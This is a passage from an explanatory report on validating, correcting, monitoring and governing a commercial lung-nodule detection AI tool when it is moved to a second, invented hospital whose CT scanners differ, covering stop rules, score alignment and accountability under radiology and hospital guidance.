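B also needs a rule for when the tool finds a nodule that the radiologist misses. If nobody looks at the hidden output until the trial ends, the patient could wait weeks for a follow-up scan. A radiologist who is not reading that day's scans could check the disagreements every week and contact the patient's doctor when the tool was right.

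### The first readers and the decision

After a successful silent-mode trial, B can give the tool to two or three radiologists. *Does It Work, Help, and Stay?* (2025), a framework for radiology departments, also puts a limited trial between the offline test and full deployment. B's limited trial is the first chance to see how its radiologists respond to the marks, using the log of their first and final findings and the time each scan takes.

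Asking radiologists for their opinion is useful but does not measure accuracy. In Montreal, clinicians rated only 15% of the AI reports and gave 78% of those a positive rating. Kadoury and colleagues note that clinicians review flagged and disputed cases more often than others. The written reasons were more informative than the ratings. Of the 140 negative ratings, 41 cited a missed finding and 19 cited the wrong images or the wrong side of the body.

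Agreement with radiologists can also be a poor criterion. *Construction and application of high‐quality development model for public hospitals* describes an otherwise thorough programme in which a hospital tested its AI products on 10,000 past cases, with two expert readers for each and a third for disagreements. The hospital then ran a three-month pilot and required more than 90% agreement before full deployment. But if only 5% of scans show a disease, a tool that never flags anything will agree with a perfect radiologist 95% of the time. B should set separate requirements for sensitivity and specificity.

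B's criteria might look like this:

| Stage | Invented requirement |
|---|---|
| Retrospective test | Lower end of the 95% interval for sensitivity at least 80%; specificity at least 75% |
| Retrospective test, each scanner | No scanner with a sensitivity below 80% |
| Paired reconstructions | At least 95% of nodules in the same size category with both kernels |
| Silent-mode trial | At least 98% of eligible scans processed; no more than 14 flagged scans a day |
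| First readers | No more missed nodules than without the tool; no increase in median reading time |

B has to choose the numbers, based on what it can tolerate, before it sees any results. Otherwise, managers who want the tool soon could justify accepting 76%. B will also be less certain whether each scanner meets its requirement than whether the tool meets the overall one, unless it collects 139 scans with a nodule from every machine.

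If the tool meets every requirement, the governance group can consider approving it. If it fails and B finds a likely cause, such as the sharp kernel, B can change the reconstruction or reset the threshold and test again. The new test needs fresh scans, because B will have used the old ones to choose the correction.

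## Correcting the tool and monitoring it after it goes live

If the tool fails hospital B's test, the two invented hospitals can change the images it receives, the scores it produces or the model itself, or they can decide not to use it at B. It makes sense to start with the images, because a small correction is easier to check and undo than a large one.

The correction also has to match the cause. Castro and colleagues warn that annotation shift may require relabeling the data, and that nobody can correct manifestation shift without strong assumptions about how the disease differs. If B's panel counted 3 mm spots as nodules and A's did not, rereading B's scans by A's rule might solve the whole problem.

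### Changing what the tool receives

B's radiologists can keep their sharp kernel while the scanner makes a second, medium-smooth reconstruction only for the tool. This needs no extra radiation, and B can test it with paired reconstructions. The smoother kernel will reduce some of the grain caused by B's lower dose, but it won't reproduce A's images exactly, since each manufacturer designs its own kernels. Doubling the dose would bring the images closer to A's, but it would expose every patient to more radiation just for the software, since B's radiologists can already read the scans at 1 mGy.

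If only one of B's machines fails, a routing rule in the archive can keep its scans away from the tool. B needs separate results for each scanner to justify such a rule. Staff may then wrongly assume the tool has checked the excluded scans. The Royal College of Radiologists (2026) gives a hypothetical example in *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*, its guidance for British hospitals. A hospital uses AI to move urgent head scans up the reading queue, but the tool doesn't cover children. A radiographer notices an abnormality on a child's scan and tells nobody, expecting the AI to flag it, and the report of a brain haemorrhage comes hours late. B should therefore label every excluded scan "not processed".

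Harmonisation software alters images to resemble those from another scanner. One simple version applies a tone curve, which maps each brightness level to a new one in the same way across the whole image. *Learning to Harmonize Cross-vendor X-ray Images by Non-linear Image Dynamics Correction* (2025) trained a small network to choose such curves for mammograms, using images that did not include the least dense or the densest breasts. Larger versions of the network did better on the validation images but worse on the test images, a sign that they had adapted to the training patients as well as to the scanner. A more powerful network that could also change fine detail might smooth away B's small nodules along with the grain.

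Scanning the same tissue on several machines makes this easier to avoid. *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) used the SCORPION samples, each scanned on five machines, to correct a network's internal features instead of its images. The correction brought features from different scanners 16% to 39% closer together, although in one setting it moved 2.4% of cases further apart. Closer features do not guarantee more accurate diagnoses. Software could learn a similar correction for the kernel from B's paired reconstructions, but not for the detector or the X-ray beam.

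### Aligning the scores

A hospital can also leave the images alone and correct the scores. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, call their method unsupervised prediction alignment. It needs scores from both hospitals but no diagnoses from the new one:

1. Staff collect the tool's scores for a reference set from A and for recent scans from one of B's scanners. For each set, the software calculates what share of scans falls below each score.
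2. The software pairs the scores that have the same share of scans below them. Suppose 73% of A's scans score below 0.40 and 73% of B's score below 0.47. A score of 0.47 at B then becomes 0.40. Straight lines connect the paired scores to cover the values in between.
3. The software converts every new score from that scanner in the same way, and B keeps A's operating threshold.

The researchers tested alignment on a mammography network with a threshold set on Hologic images. On an IMS Giotto machine in Hungary, alignment raised Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) from 0.295 to 0.651. On Siemens and GE machines, the index hardly changed, but alignment restored most of the intended balance between sensitivity and specificity. Alignment can also repair calibration. In one example, the expected calibration error rose from 13 percentage points on the reference scanner to 29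 on a new one, and alignment reduced it to 14.

As few as 250 examinations from the new scanner were enough. If B's 200 weekly scans are split equally among three scanners, each would take about four weeks to supply that many. Several of the researchers worked for Kheiron, which makes Mia.

Alignment keeps the scores in the same order, so it cannot improve the AUC. It also assumes that disease is about equally common at both hospitals. In the earlier example where nodules are twice as common at B, the tool flags 340 of 1,000 scans instead of 270 without being any less accurate. Alignment removes the 70 extra flags as if the scanner had caused them.

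| Invented hospital B, 1,000 scans | Flags before → after | Nodules missed before → after | False alarms before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodules are twice as common | 340 → 270 | 20 → 35 | 160 → 105 |
| Grain causes false alarms (best case) | 340 → 270 | 10 → 10 | 250 → 180 |

The same correction can restore A's accuracy or hide 15 more nodules, and B's managers would see 270 flags either way.

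The published tests could not reveal much of this problem. In the mammography sets, only 1.8% to 2.5% of images showed cancer. At the invented tool's accuracy, doubling prevalence from 2% to 4% would raise the flag rate only from 21.4% to 22.8%, while doubling it from 10% to 20% would raise the flag rate from 27% to 34%. The researchers also tested tissue images, but exactly half of the images in every set were cancerous.

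If B knows its prevalence, it can change the reference set to match. A's 100 scans with a nodule and 400 of those without one make a set with 20% prevalence. The tool flags 90 of the scans with a nodule and 80 of those without, or 34% of the set, so alignment would leave B's 340 flags unchanged. Roschewitz and colleagues advise against automatic correction when the cause of a shift is unknown. They suggest waiting a few days between detecting a shift and correcting it, so that a person can investigate.

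After a failed validation, B already has expert labels and can use them to reset the threshold directly. Alignment is more useful later, when a scanner upgrade changes the scores and nobody has yet read the new scans.

### Changing the model or refusing it

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on labelled scans from the new site, while retraining starts again with those scans included. Both can improve the ranking, but they need many scans labelled by experts, plus a fresh set for the next test. They also need the maker's help, since hospitals can rarely alter a commercial model and the law limits changes to a cleared device. With too few scans, the model may learn quirks of B's patients. It may also get worse on A's images, so A would have to retest any version it shared with B.

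Correcting a tool may improve it only slightly. *The silent trial* describes a model for detecting obstructed kidneys in young children that did much worse on new patients. The new patients were younger than the original ones, more of them had an obstruction on the right, and their images looked different even after the same processing. The researchers added age and the side of the body to the model. The AUC rose slightly and the other measures did not change, perhaps because neither addition addressed the difference in the images.

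Working with a maker over a longer period can achieve more. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* reports that a product used in Moscow became more accurate and stable through repeated testing and updates. Its 33 users sent 8,406 responses and agreed with the model in 79% of them. But the product had gone through five calibration tests by January 2023, which took much longer than the month B's managers have in mind.

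Refusing the tool is the right choice if it still ranks B's scans poorly after a change of reconstruction and the maker has no better version. B would lose relatively little, because a radiologist reads every scan in full anyway. B would need to block the route from the shared archive to the tool, or staff might start sending scans to the tool informally.

### Monitoring outputs and inputs

Even if the smoother reconstruction works and the tool goes live at B, its performance can still drift, or change over time. A scanner upgrade can cause drift overnight, as happened in Scotland, although the American College of Radiology's practice parameter describes drift as gradual.

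*High Time for Pathology AI* describes drift as a risk, not a certainty. It cites a study by Vela and colleagues in which performance declined in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset. The combinations came from many fields, so the figure is weak evidence of how often diagnostic tools decline. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) report in *State of the AI* that hospitals have published few accounts of their own monitoring. Their institution, the Mayo Clinic, has put 17 of its own algorithms into radiology practice.

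Hospitals can monitor the tool by comparing its outputs with radiologists' reports. Those in the Assess-AI registry submit the AI results, the report text, patient demographics and details of each scan. According to the American College of Radiology's *Assess-AI FAQs*, a language model is used to identify findings in each report, such as whether the radiologist found bleeding in the brain. The registry then calculates how often the AI and the reports agree, and compares this rate with national figures and with similar hospitals. Staff can look up the disagreements locally. The College's May 2026 list of supported uses includes lung clots and breast density but not lung nodules, so B may have to make its own comparison.

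When the tool and the radiologist both miss a nodule, that still counts as agreement. If radiologists adopt the tool's mistakes after seeing its marks, the agreement rate can rise as accuracy falls. B can avoid this by comparing the tool's output with the findings its radiologists record before the marks appear.

A change in the rate can be informative even if the rate is biased. The Royal College of Radiologists advises that hospitals checking for change do not always need a full reference standard, as long as they use the same method each time. In its example, disagreement about collapsed lungs rises from 3% to 8% over two audits, and the hospital reviews the affected cases.

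Monitoring inputs can give an earlier warning. Header fields show a new software version, kernel or dose on the first scan after a change. But some changes may not appear in the header. In Soliman's experiment, two different reconstructions both had the label "STANDARD", so B should also measure noise and sharpness from the pixels.

A change in the images is a reason to check the tool's outputs, but it does not show whether patients are at risk. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) describes a method called MedShift, which groups external images by how unusual they are. A classifier became more accurate when researchers removed the most unusual groups, which differed in positioning, noise and quality. In the COVID-19 study of conformal prediction, however, the strength of the shift signal was almost unrelated to the size of the failures.

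### Finding out what has changed

The method from Roschewitz and colleagues for separating prevalence shift from a change in the images can help with that check. It starts with two statistical tests. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the old and new distributions of scores. The maximum mean discrepancy test compares the images' features, repeatedly shuffling the old and new images together to estimate how often chance alone would produce as large a difference.

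Both tests are necessary. With 1,000 chest X-rays, the feature test detected every change in scanner mix or sex ratio but only 65% of changes in prevalence. The score test was better at detecting changes in prevalence but worse at detecting the others. Together, the tests detected nearly every change.

If either test finds a difference, the software matches the reference set to the new prevalence, and a second comparison points to the cause.

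| Result after matching prevalence | Likely cause | What B should do |
|---|---|---|
| Features no longer differ | Prevalence shift | Confirm it with expert readings; do not align the scores to the old reference set |
| Features still differ, but a difference in scores has gone | Prevalence and the images have both changed | Have the panel read new scans before any correction |
| Features still differ, with no sign that prevalence explains the scores | The images have changed | Check the kernel, dose and software version; consider alignment |

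With 500 test images, the method correctly identified prevalence shifts 91% of the time and changes in the images 87% of the time. It identified a combined change in prevalence and sex ratio in 75% of cases. Combined changes also make automatic alignment risky, so B should not rely on the software's result alone. The researchers tested the method on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs, and results may differ for CT.

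The method cannot distinguish the effect of a new scanner from that of new patients, so B should also compare the patients' ages, sex and referral routes before and after the change. If only one scanner's images changed, and they changed on the day of its upgrade, a change in the patients is an unlikely cause.

### A monitoring rule for B

Factories use statistical process control to separate ordinary variation from a real change, and *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* describes a proposal to do the same for medical AI. B could chart two numbers for each scanner every week: the share of scans flagged and the share with low confidence. Its control limits would be:

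limits = p ± 3 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the usual share, measured while the tool was known to be working well, and n is the number of scans. Suppose B's usual shares are the same as A's. Each of B's three scanners makes about 67 scans a week.

| One scanner at invented hospital B | Usual share | Limits for one week (67 scans) | Limits for four weeks (267 scans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans flagged | 27% | 11% to 43% | 19% to 35% |
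| Low-confidence results | 12% | 0% to 24% | 6% to 18% |

The weekly limits would cause roughly one false alarm a year across the three scanners. Limits of two standard deviations would cause more than a dozen, and staff might stop responding to alarms.

B also needs the four-week figures because a week's scans reveal only large changes. If an upgrade raised every score by 0.20, the flag rate would rise to about 55%, and the first full week would almost certainly trigger the alarm. If the upgrade lowered every score by 0.20, the rate would fall to about 15% and the tool would miss more than twice as many nodules. The weekly figures would reveal this fall only about 20% of the time, compared with about 97% for the four-week figures. A rise from 27% to 34% would more often than not stay within both sets of limits.

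The rule could be:

1. Staff update the charts every Monday and start a new chart whenever the software of the scanner or the tool changes.
2. If a figure falls outside its limits, staff check the headers and the routing within one working day. The panel reads 50 randomly chosen recent scans from that scanner.
3. B switches the tool off for that scanner if both figures are outside their limits at once, if either is outside for two weeks running, or if the tool missed three or more nodules in the 50 scans.
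4. The tool stays off until staff have found the cause and the tool has passed a new test.

This third step is the stop rule. With A's prevalence and sensitivity, about 40% of samples of 50 scans would contain at least one missed nodule, but only about one sample in 70 would contain three or more. The rule can be strict because B's radiologists read every scan in full, with or without the tool. The American College of Radiology also tells practices to consider stop rules, but all its examples concern children, such as repeated misrouting of their scans.

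If B uses score alignment, it must chart the original scores, because aligned scores match A's distribution by design and the flag rate would stay close to 27% whatever happened to the images. The charts also cannot show a kernel change that distorts nodule sizes without affecting flags or confidence, so B needs the measurements of noise and sharpness to detect one.

### Retesting after an upgrade

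Scanner upgrades and AI upgrades need different tests. Stored scans can't be used to test the tool after a scanner upgrade, because they were made with the scanner's old software. B can scan a phantom just before and just after the upgrade, then run the tool in silent mode on new patients until it has about 250 scans from that machine. The panel should read a sample of these scans before radiologists see the tool's marks again.

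After an AI upgrade, stored scans are ideal for comparing the two versions, because B can run both on the same images. The Royal College of Radiologists describes an audit of this kind for software that measures lung nodules. The old and new versions disagreed about the number of nodules in 80% of cases, and in about 20% of patients the measured size changed enough to alter follow-up. The audit does not establish which version was right. However, if the old version measured a patient's earlier scan and the new version measured the later one, a nodule could appear to have grown.

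An update can improve a tool's average performance and still make some results worse. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran versions 1.7 and 2.1 of Transpara, a commercial product, on 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations. Transpara scores each examination from 1 to 10, where 10 means high risk. For cancers found at screening, the AUC rose from 0.949 with version 1.7 to 0.976 with version 2.1. Interval cancers are those diagnosed between screening rounds, after a woman has been cleared.

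| Cancers with a score of 10 | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 | Gained a 10 | Lost a 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found at screening (737) | 642 | 689 | 58 | 11 |
| Interval cancers (200) | 90 | 89 | 23 | 24 |

The totals for interval cancers are almost identical, but 47 of the 200 women moved into or out of the highest category. Of the 11 screening cancers that no longer scored 10, three had looked at least moderately suspicious to both radiologists. The new version also gave a 10 to 963 of the 3,071 women whom radiologists had recalled unnecessarily, up from 774. All the images came from one model of Siemens machine, so the update could have different effects on other equipment.

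A hospital can make such a comparison with far fewer than 117,709 examinations. British researchers ran two versions of another mammography product on 600 cases from the national scheme that tests human readers. The AUC was 0.93 for the old version and 0.94 for the new one, a difference that could be due to chance. Because the diagnoses were already known, the researchers did not have to wait years for follow-up. B's panel-read scans could serve the same purpose if they come from its current scanners and software. Staff should look at the totals and at every scan on which the two versions disagree.

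B can do this only if it knows an update is coming. The American College of Radiology asks makers to notify customers before they deploy a new version, and B could make this a requirement in its contract. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends a rollback plan for every update. B would therefore keep the old version available until the new one has passed the test and run within the control limits for at least four weeks.

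## Who in the hospitals answers for the deployment decision

The tests and stop rules for the invented hospital B are useful only if someone runs the tests and someone has the power to enforce the rules. B has radiologists who read the scans, a physicist who looks after the scanners and managers who want the tool running next month. If a patient is harmed, each of them could believe that somebody else had approved the tool.

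### Responsibility, accountability and liability

A person is responsible for a task if it is their job to do it. At B, the medical physicist might be responsible for comparing the scan protocols with the tool's instructions for use. A person or group is accountable for a decision if they had the power to decide differently and must explain their choice afterwards. Liability is a legal obligation, usually to pay compensation, and courts decide who has it.

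Responsibility, accountability and liability can fall on different people. Suppose an IT technician at hospital B sets the archive to send the tool 5 mm slices instead of 1 mm slices, and the tool misses a small cancer. The technician is responsible for the routing. The governance group is accountable for letting the tool go live without a routing check. A court might hold the hospital liable as the technician's employer.

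Accountability is harder to hand over than tasks. Hospital B can ask hospital A's panel to read B's test scans, and the panel is then responsible for reading them carefully, but B's governance group still has to explain why it considered the results good enough.

In the United States, it is unclear who should set the rules for medical AI, who should validate the models and who should pay when things go wrong, Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen write in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*.

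### The problem of many hands

Political theorists use the phrase "many hands" for cases where so many people contributed to an outcome that it is hard to hold any one of them to account. Deploying a diagnostic tool at a new hospital fits this description well, because the knowledge needed to judge the tool is spread across many people.

| At invented hospital B | Knows | Probably does not know |
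|---|---|---|
| The tool's maker | Which scans the tool learned from and was tested on | B's kernel and dose, unless someone tells the company |
| Medical physicist | B's scan settings and what an upgrade does to the images | How the tool responds to those images |
| IT staff | Which scans reached the tool and which jobs failed | Whether the results were right |
| Radiologist | What the scan on the screen shows | How often the tool is wrong across the hospital |
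| Manager | Staffing, waiting times and the contract | What a rise in low-confidence results means |
| Governance group | What the others report | What they leave out |

The deployment can go wrong even if nobody is careless. The physicist knows that B uses a sharp kernel, and the maker may know that the tool has never processed images made with one, but the two may never speak. In the Scottish study, explaining the jump in recalls likewise required both the recall figures and the image headers.

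Adding more people to the decision does not solve this. Somebody has to collect what each person knows, and one identifiable group has to decide.

### How radiology guidance divides the work

The American College of Radiology's practice parameter, written with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM), makes a governance group responsible for the deployment decision. The group oversees the choice of tools, local testing, deployment, monitoring, rollback and retirement. It needs at least one imaging physician who can lead it. The other members are people who run, support or use the tools, including physicists, IT staff, data scientists, administrators and lawyers.

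One person may fill several roles, and a practice can fill some of them with staff from a parent organisation, a vendor or a regional partnership. B could therefore ask A's data scientist to calculate how many scans a test requires, and would not need its own.

Members should be impartial about the tool under review. A radiologist who wants a new tool brings the request to the group and, if already a member, should withdraw from the review and the decision. A tool's maker would not normally take part in discussions about deploying it. B's managers have much the same conflict because they have promised a launch date, so it makes sense to let them explain the staffing problem and then have them leave the room.

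The group keeps minutes that record its decisions, the risks it has accepted, and the conditions for rolling back or retiring a tool. For example, the group might accept the risk that nobody has tested the tool on B's oldest scanner. Once this is in the minutes, no member can later claim the gap was an oversight, and the next member to read them knows what to check.

Each practice should also keep an inventory of its AI tools. An entry covers the version, the deployment date and setting, the intended use, the local test results, the routing rules, training logs, monitoring data and contacts. A and B need separate entries even if they run the same version, because their scanners differ and their operating thresholds may too.

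Medical physicists deal most directly with acquisition shift. They check that the tool receives the right input, examine how its results depend on scan protocols, contribute to local validation and assess how changes in protocol or hardware affect the tool. They can also help set the conditions for a rollback. Radiologists should understand how the scanner, protocol and reconstruction may affect the output. Legal staff advise on which uses the regulator's clearance covers.

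Finally, practices should decide who has the authority to take a tool offline. The College leaves that choice to them. It also doesn't specify how a governance group should settle a disagreement, which matters if the physicist objects and everyone else wants to go ahead. A simple majority vote would let five people who have never examined the kernel outvote the one who has, so B could adopt a rule that an objection about the images blocks approval until someone has tested it.

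### The Joint Commission guidance and the certificates

The most prominent US guidance for hospitals as a whole is *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*. The Joint Commission, the main accreditor of US hospitals, published it in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a clinician-led group that includes industry members.

| | American College of Radiology (2026) | Joint Commission and CHAI (2025) |
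|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI used in imaging | AI used in care, support services and administration |
| Who oversees the tools | A governance group with at least one imaging physician | A formal structure with a designated leader who has technical expertise; an existing committee can do the work |
| Who hears about problems | The governance group, through a documented escalation pathway | The hospital's governing board, leadership and vendors |
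| Who monitors | The practice, with help from physicists and registries | Parties named in hospital policy, with vendors' duties discussed during contracting |
| Who can switch a tool off | A person or group chosen in advance | Not specified |
| Reporting outside the hospital | Possible device failures assessed for official reporting | Voluntary, confidential reports to an independent organisation, plus FDA channels for regulated devices |

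The two documents complement each other. B would take its stop authority and its physicist's duties from the radiology document, and the duty to keep its board informed from the hospital-wide one. That duty is important because a governance group may be reluctant to refuse a tool that senior managers have already announced, while a board that receives regular reports can ask why a test was skipped.

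Both documents are general. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI* notes that the hospital-wide guidance gives few specifics on how to apply its principles. CHAI published more detailed playbooks in 2026. They cover oversight committees, risk assessments and vendor supervision, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy.

A few days later, the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification based on the same principles. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* lists the certification's five areas: governance, data management, risk and bias reduction, monitoring and validation, and transparency and training. Organisations can apply even if the Joint Commission does not accredit them. The programme certifies the organisation and does not validate any AI product.

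Radiology has its own scheme, the ACR Recognized Center for Healthcare-AI (ARCH-AI), which the American College of Radiology (ACR) started in June 2024. Sites attest that they have met its requirements, according to Applied Radiology's *ACR Launches First Medical Practice AI QA Program*. They need a governance group, an inventory, local testing and monitoring. Radiology Business' *American College of Radiology to launch AI accreditation program* describes ARCH-AI as a less formal forerunner that the ACR plans to retire once full accreditation exists. Imaging Technology News reports that the accreditation programme announced in December 2026 will examine how facilities select, deploy, monitor and govern imaging AI, including some AI that the FDA does not regulate.

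If hospital A held every one of these certificates, hospital B would have good reason to trust A's panel and record-keeping, but would still know nothing about how the tool performs on a sharp-kernel scan at 1 mGy.

### How many hospitals test AI locally

Most US hospitals that use predictive models have tested their accuracy locally, but many have not. In a study led by Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota, 61% of hospitals with predictive models had tested them for accuracy and 44% for bias. Healthcare Dive reports that these figures count only tests on a health system's own data, and that 65% of hospitals used such models.

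Later figures look better in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, an analysis of the American Hospital Association's surveys that Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) did for the US government. In 2024, 82% of hospitals with predictive AI evaluated it for accuracy, 74% checked it for bias and 79% evaluated or monitored it after it went live, according to Healthcare Dive. The rise from 61% to 82% may partly reflect different measures, since a hospital can evaluate a model without using its own patients' data.

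In the same analysis, nearly three-quarters of hospitals named more than one body as accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and a quarter named four or more. They most often named committees or task forces and department heads. A hospital with four accountable bodies may be thorough, or it may have a many-hands problem, and a survey is not enough to tell which. It would help to know how many of those bodies had ever refused a tool.

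These figures are all for predictive models, such as those that estimate a patient's risk of returning to hospital. The figures for imaging tools may be better or worse. Enrollment in the College's Assess-AI registry is one sign of activity in radiology. By June 2026, 26 health systems with 171 facilities had enrolled, according to AuntMinnie's *SIIM*, a report from the society's annual meeting. That is a modest number for a country with thousands of hospitals.

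Small hospitals are the least likely to test models locally. Nong's study found more local evaluation at hospitals with high operating margins and at those in a health system. Hospitals with fewer resources tended to buy models off the shelf. Palmieri and colleagues note that nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and expect such hospitals to rely on the vendor's assurances.

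They also ask why thousands of hospitals should each repeat the work. State agencies license doctors, so hospitals do not have to examine every doctor's competence from scratch, but no such agency exists for AI. CHAI has proposed a network of private laboratories to vet algorithms, a plan the Trump administration opposes. Central testing would save B a great deal of effort if the laboratory had tested the tool on B's model of scanner with B's kernel. The match would have to be close, though, because in the mammography results a software upgrade alone upset a threshold on the same machines. B would still need at least a short local test.

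Detailed accounts of how a health system decides whether to deploy an AI tool are hard to find. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey network, announced in July that it was the first to earn the Joint Commission's certificate. It describes a formal governance structure, evaluation and monitoring of its AI tools, and role-specific training so that staff can explain to patients how the tools support their care. But the announcement doesn't name a committee, a test that tools must pass or a tool that failed one, so B could not copy the process from it. *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission's responsible health AI certification* (Hughes, 2026) reports the network's medical informatics chief as saying that it had been refining its governance for years, whereas B's managers have allowed a month.

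### Whether A's approval covers B

A's governance group approved the tool for A's own scanners, patients and radiologists. If one board governs both hospitals, it can give A's group the power to decide for B, but if each hospital has its own board, A's approval is only advice to B. The College expects a practice's own group to work with any group at a higher level of the organisation, which suggests that a higher-level approval should not replace the local one.

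The authority to order deployment is also separate from the evidence for it. A shared board could validly order B to use the tool, but giving the order would add no evidence about B's scans.

Suppose the invented hospitals have separate boards. They could share the decision in three ways.

| | Who has the data | Who has the authority | Who has the patients | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A decides for both | A knows the tool well but not B's images | A, if B's board agrees | B | B's staff notice a problem and assume that A is handling it |
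| B decides alone | B has the scans, the settings and the logs | B | B | B lacks experts, and its managers are in a hurry |
| Joint sign-off | Both, if they share their records | Both to start, either to stop | B | Each hospital assumes that the other has checked |

Leaving the decision to A would be quick, and A has two years' experience, a working panel and chest specialists. But A's group would be deciding about patients its doctors do not treat, using scans its physicists did not set up. A might also have an interest in the outcome, for instance if adding a second hospital reduced the price of its contract.

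Hospital B has the best claim to the final decision because it treats the patients and controls the scanners. But if it decides alone, its staff may not know what to ask. A radiologist at Hospital A who has spent two years seeing the tool mislabel nodules would recognise some problems at once.

Joint sign-off combines the two kinds of knowledge, but both parties can easily sign without either one checking. To prevent this, each signature should cover a specific statement. A's panel lead would sign that the test method was sound. B's governance group would sign that the results were good enough for B's patients, and it would be accountable for the decision to go live.

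Deployment should need both signatures to start, but either signatory should be able to stop it alone. An unnecessary stop does little harm for now, but this would change if B came to depend on the tool to clear scans that no radiologist had read.

### What the agreement should name

The Joint Commission and CHAI advise hospitals to discuss monitoring duties when they contract with a vendor, to set up channels for news of updates and problems, and to define how others may use exported data. The same points apply between two hospitals. A and B should put the following in writing:

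- **Scope.** The tool's version and each of B's scanners, with its software version, dose and kernel. Any other scanner needs a new approval.
- **The threshold.** Who may reset it at B, and a guarantee that a change for B leaves A's setting alone.
- **Notice of changes.** How many days before a scanner upgrade or a new protocol B tells A, and who passes on the maker's notices of new versions. If A holds the contract, the maker may never write to B.
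- **Monitoring.** Who updates the weekly charts, who reads the sample scans after an alarm, and which hospital pays for their time.
- **Stopping.** The people at each hospital who can switch the tool off at B, with deputies for nights and holidays, and how B's staff go back to working without it.
- **Patients.** Who contacts the patient's doctor when a later reading finds a missed nodule. For B's patients this should be B, even if a specialist at A found it.
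- **Data.** Which of B's scans A's staff and the maker may see, and whether the maker may use them for training.
- **Problems at either site.** How soon each hospital tells the other about a suspected failure. A fault in a new version could affect both.
- **The end.** What happens to the logs and the route from the archive if either hospital withdraws.

The deputies are needed because a stop rule that depends on one physicist does not work while that physicist is on holiday.

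### The decision at B

Suppose B's managers run a small pilot before any retrospective test. As in the earlier example, the tool reports low confidence on 60 of the first 200 scans. The radiology manager still wants to go live next month because the department is short of staff. The maker's representative writes that the tool is cleared.

The representative is right, but clearance does not show how the tool performs with B's kernel. It would be more useful to ask the maker whether it has test results for sharp kernels at about 1 mGy. The College encourages makers to supply results for relevant subgroups. The maker may reply that it has no results for sharp kernels at that dose.

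The manager's argument has some merit, because during a delay B's radiologists will miss some nodules that the tool would have marked. However, the tool will do little to relieve the staff shortage, since the radiologists must still read every scan and would also have false marks to dismiss. If B plans for them to read less carefully when the tool finds nothing, it is proposing a different use of the tool, which the group needs to examine as such.

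Meanwhile, the physicist finds that the scanners still hold the raw data for 50 of the 200 scans and reconstructs them with a medium-smooth kernel. The number of low-confidence scans falls from 15 with the sharp kernel to 7 with the smoother one. Nine scans lose their low-confidence label and one gains it, and a split this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. The kernel is therefore the likely cause of many of the low scores. Nobody yet knows whether the tool's answers are right with either kernel.

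B's governance group then writes its decision record.

| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Request | Give the tool to all of B's radiologists next month |
| Decision | B does not approve the request and pauses the pilot. It will test the tool on stored scans made with the smoother kernel |
| Evidence | Low confidence on 60 of 200 scans, with about 24 expected; 15 of 50 with the sharp kernel and 7 of 50 with the smoother one |
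| Still unknown | Sensitivity, specificity and prevalence at B; how often high-confidence answers are wrong |
| Maker's reply | The tool is cleared; the company has no results for B's kernel |
| Accepted risk | Until the review, radiologists may miss nodules that the tool would have marked |
| Who signs | The physicist, for the scanner settings and the kernel comparison; the IT lead, for the routing; A's panel lead, for the test method; the chair of B's group, for the decision |
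| Who takes no part in the decision | The radiology manager, who made the request, and the maker |
| Who may stop any later trial | The duty radiologist, the physicist, the chair or A's panel lead, each acting alone |
| Who may restart it | B's governance group only |
| Who is told | B's radiologists, technologists, IT staff and board; A's governance group; the maker |
| Review | In eight weeks, or within two working days if the second readings find a serious miss |

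The chair could refuse the request in one line, but the longer record is more useful. Noting the maker's reply prevents someone from presenting the clearance as new evidence in two months. The panel can use the list of unknowns to decide what to measure. Recording the accepted risk shows that the group considered how its refusal might harm patients.

The pilot also created a duty to the 60 patients with low-confidence results. Their second readings should not wait for the review, and if a report changes, the patient's doctor should be told the same day. The Joint Commission and CHAI advise hospitals to notify patients, when appropriate, that AI directly affects their care. Palmieri and colleagues observe that it is hard to decide when this is appropriate, since doctors do not normally announce every device they use. Notification seems clearly appropriate when a patient's diagnosis changed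 after a problem with the tool.

B might also warn other hospitals. As far as the group knows, nobody at B has come to harm, but another hospital may be about to run the same tool with the same kernel. ECRI, a US patient safety organisation, now accepts reports of AI-related risks from healthcare providers (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*).

### Whether the reading radiologist is accountable for everything

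Some managers and vendors would consider most of this unnecessary. In their view, the tool only advises and a qualified radiologist makes the diagnosis, so the radiologist is accountable for whatever happens.

Holding the signing radiologist responsible has some merit. The College recommends that only licensed physicians who could do the same work without the tool should rely on its output. A radiologist who signs a report has seen the images and is free to ignore every mark the tool makes. Making the signer responsible is also simple, and it avoids the many-hands problem because one radiologist signs each report.

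But the radiologist did not choose the tool, its threshold or the kernel, and may have had no power to refuse them. Accountability for a decision requires some control over it. The College places ultimate responsibility and liability for care on practices as well as on the physicians who use the tools, and it makes the governance group responsible for ensuring appropriate use. Palmieri and colleagues expect the Joint Commission guidance to shift more responsibility to hospitals, because a doctor who is sued could cite it to argue that the duty lay with the hospital.

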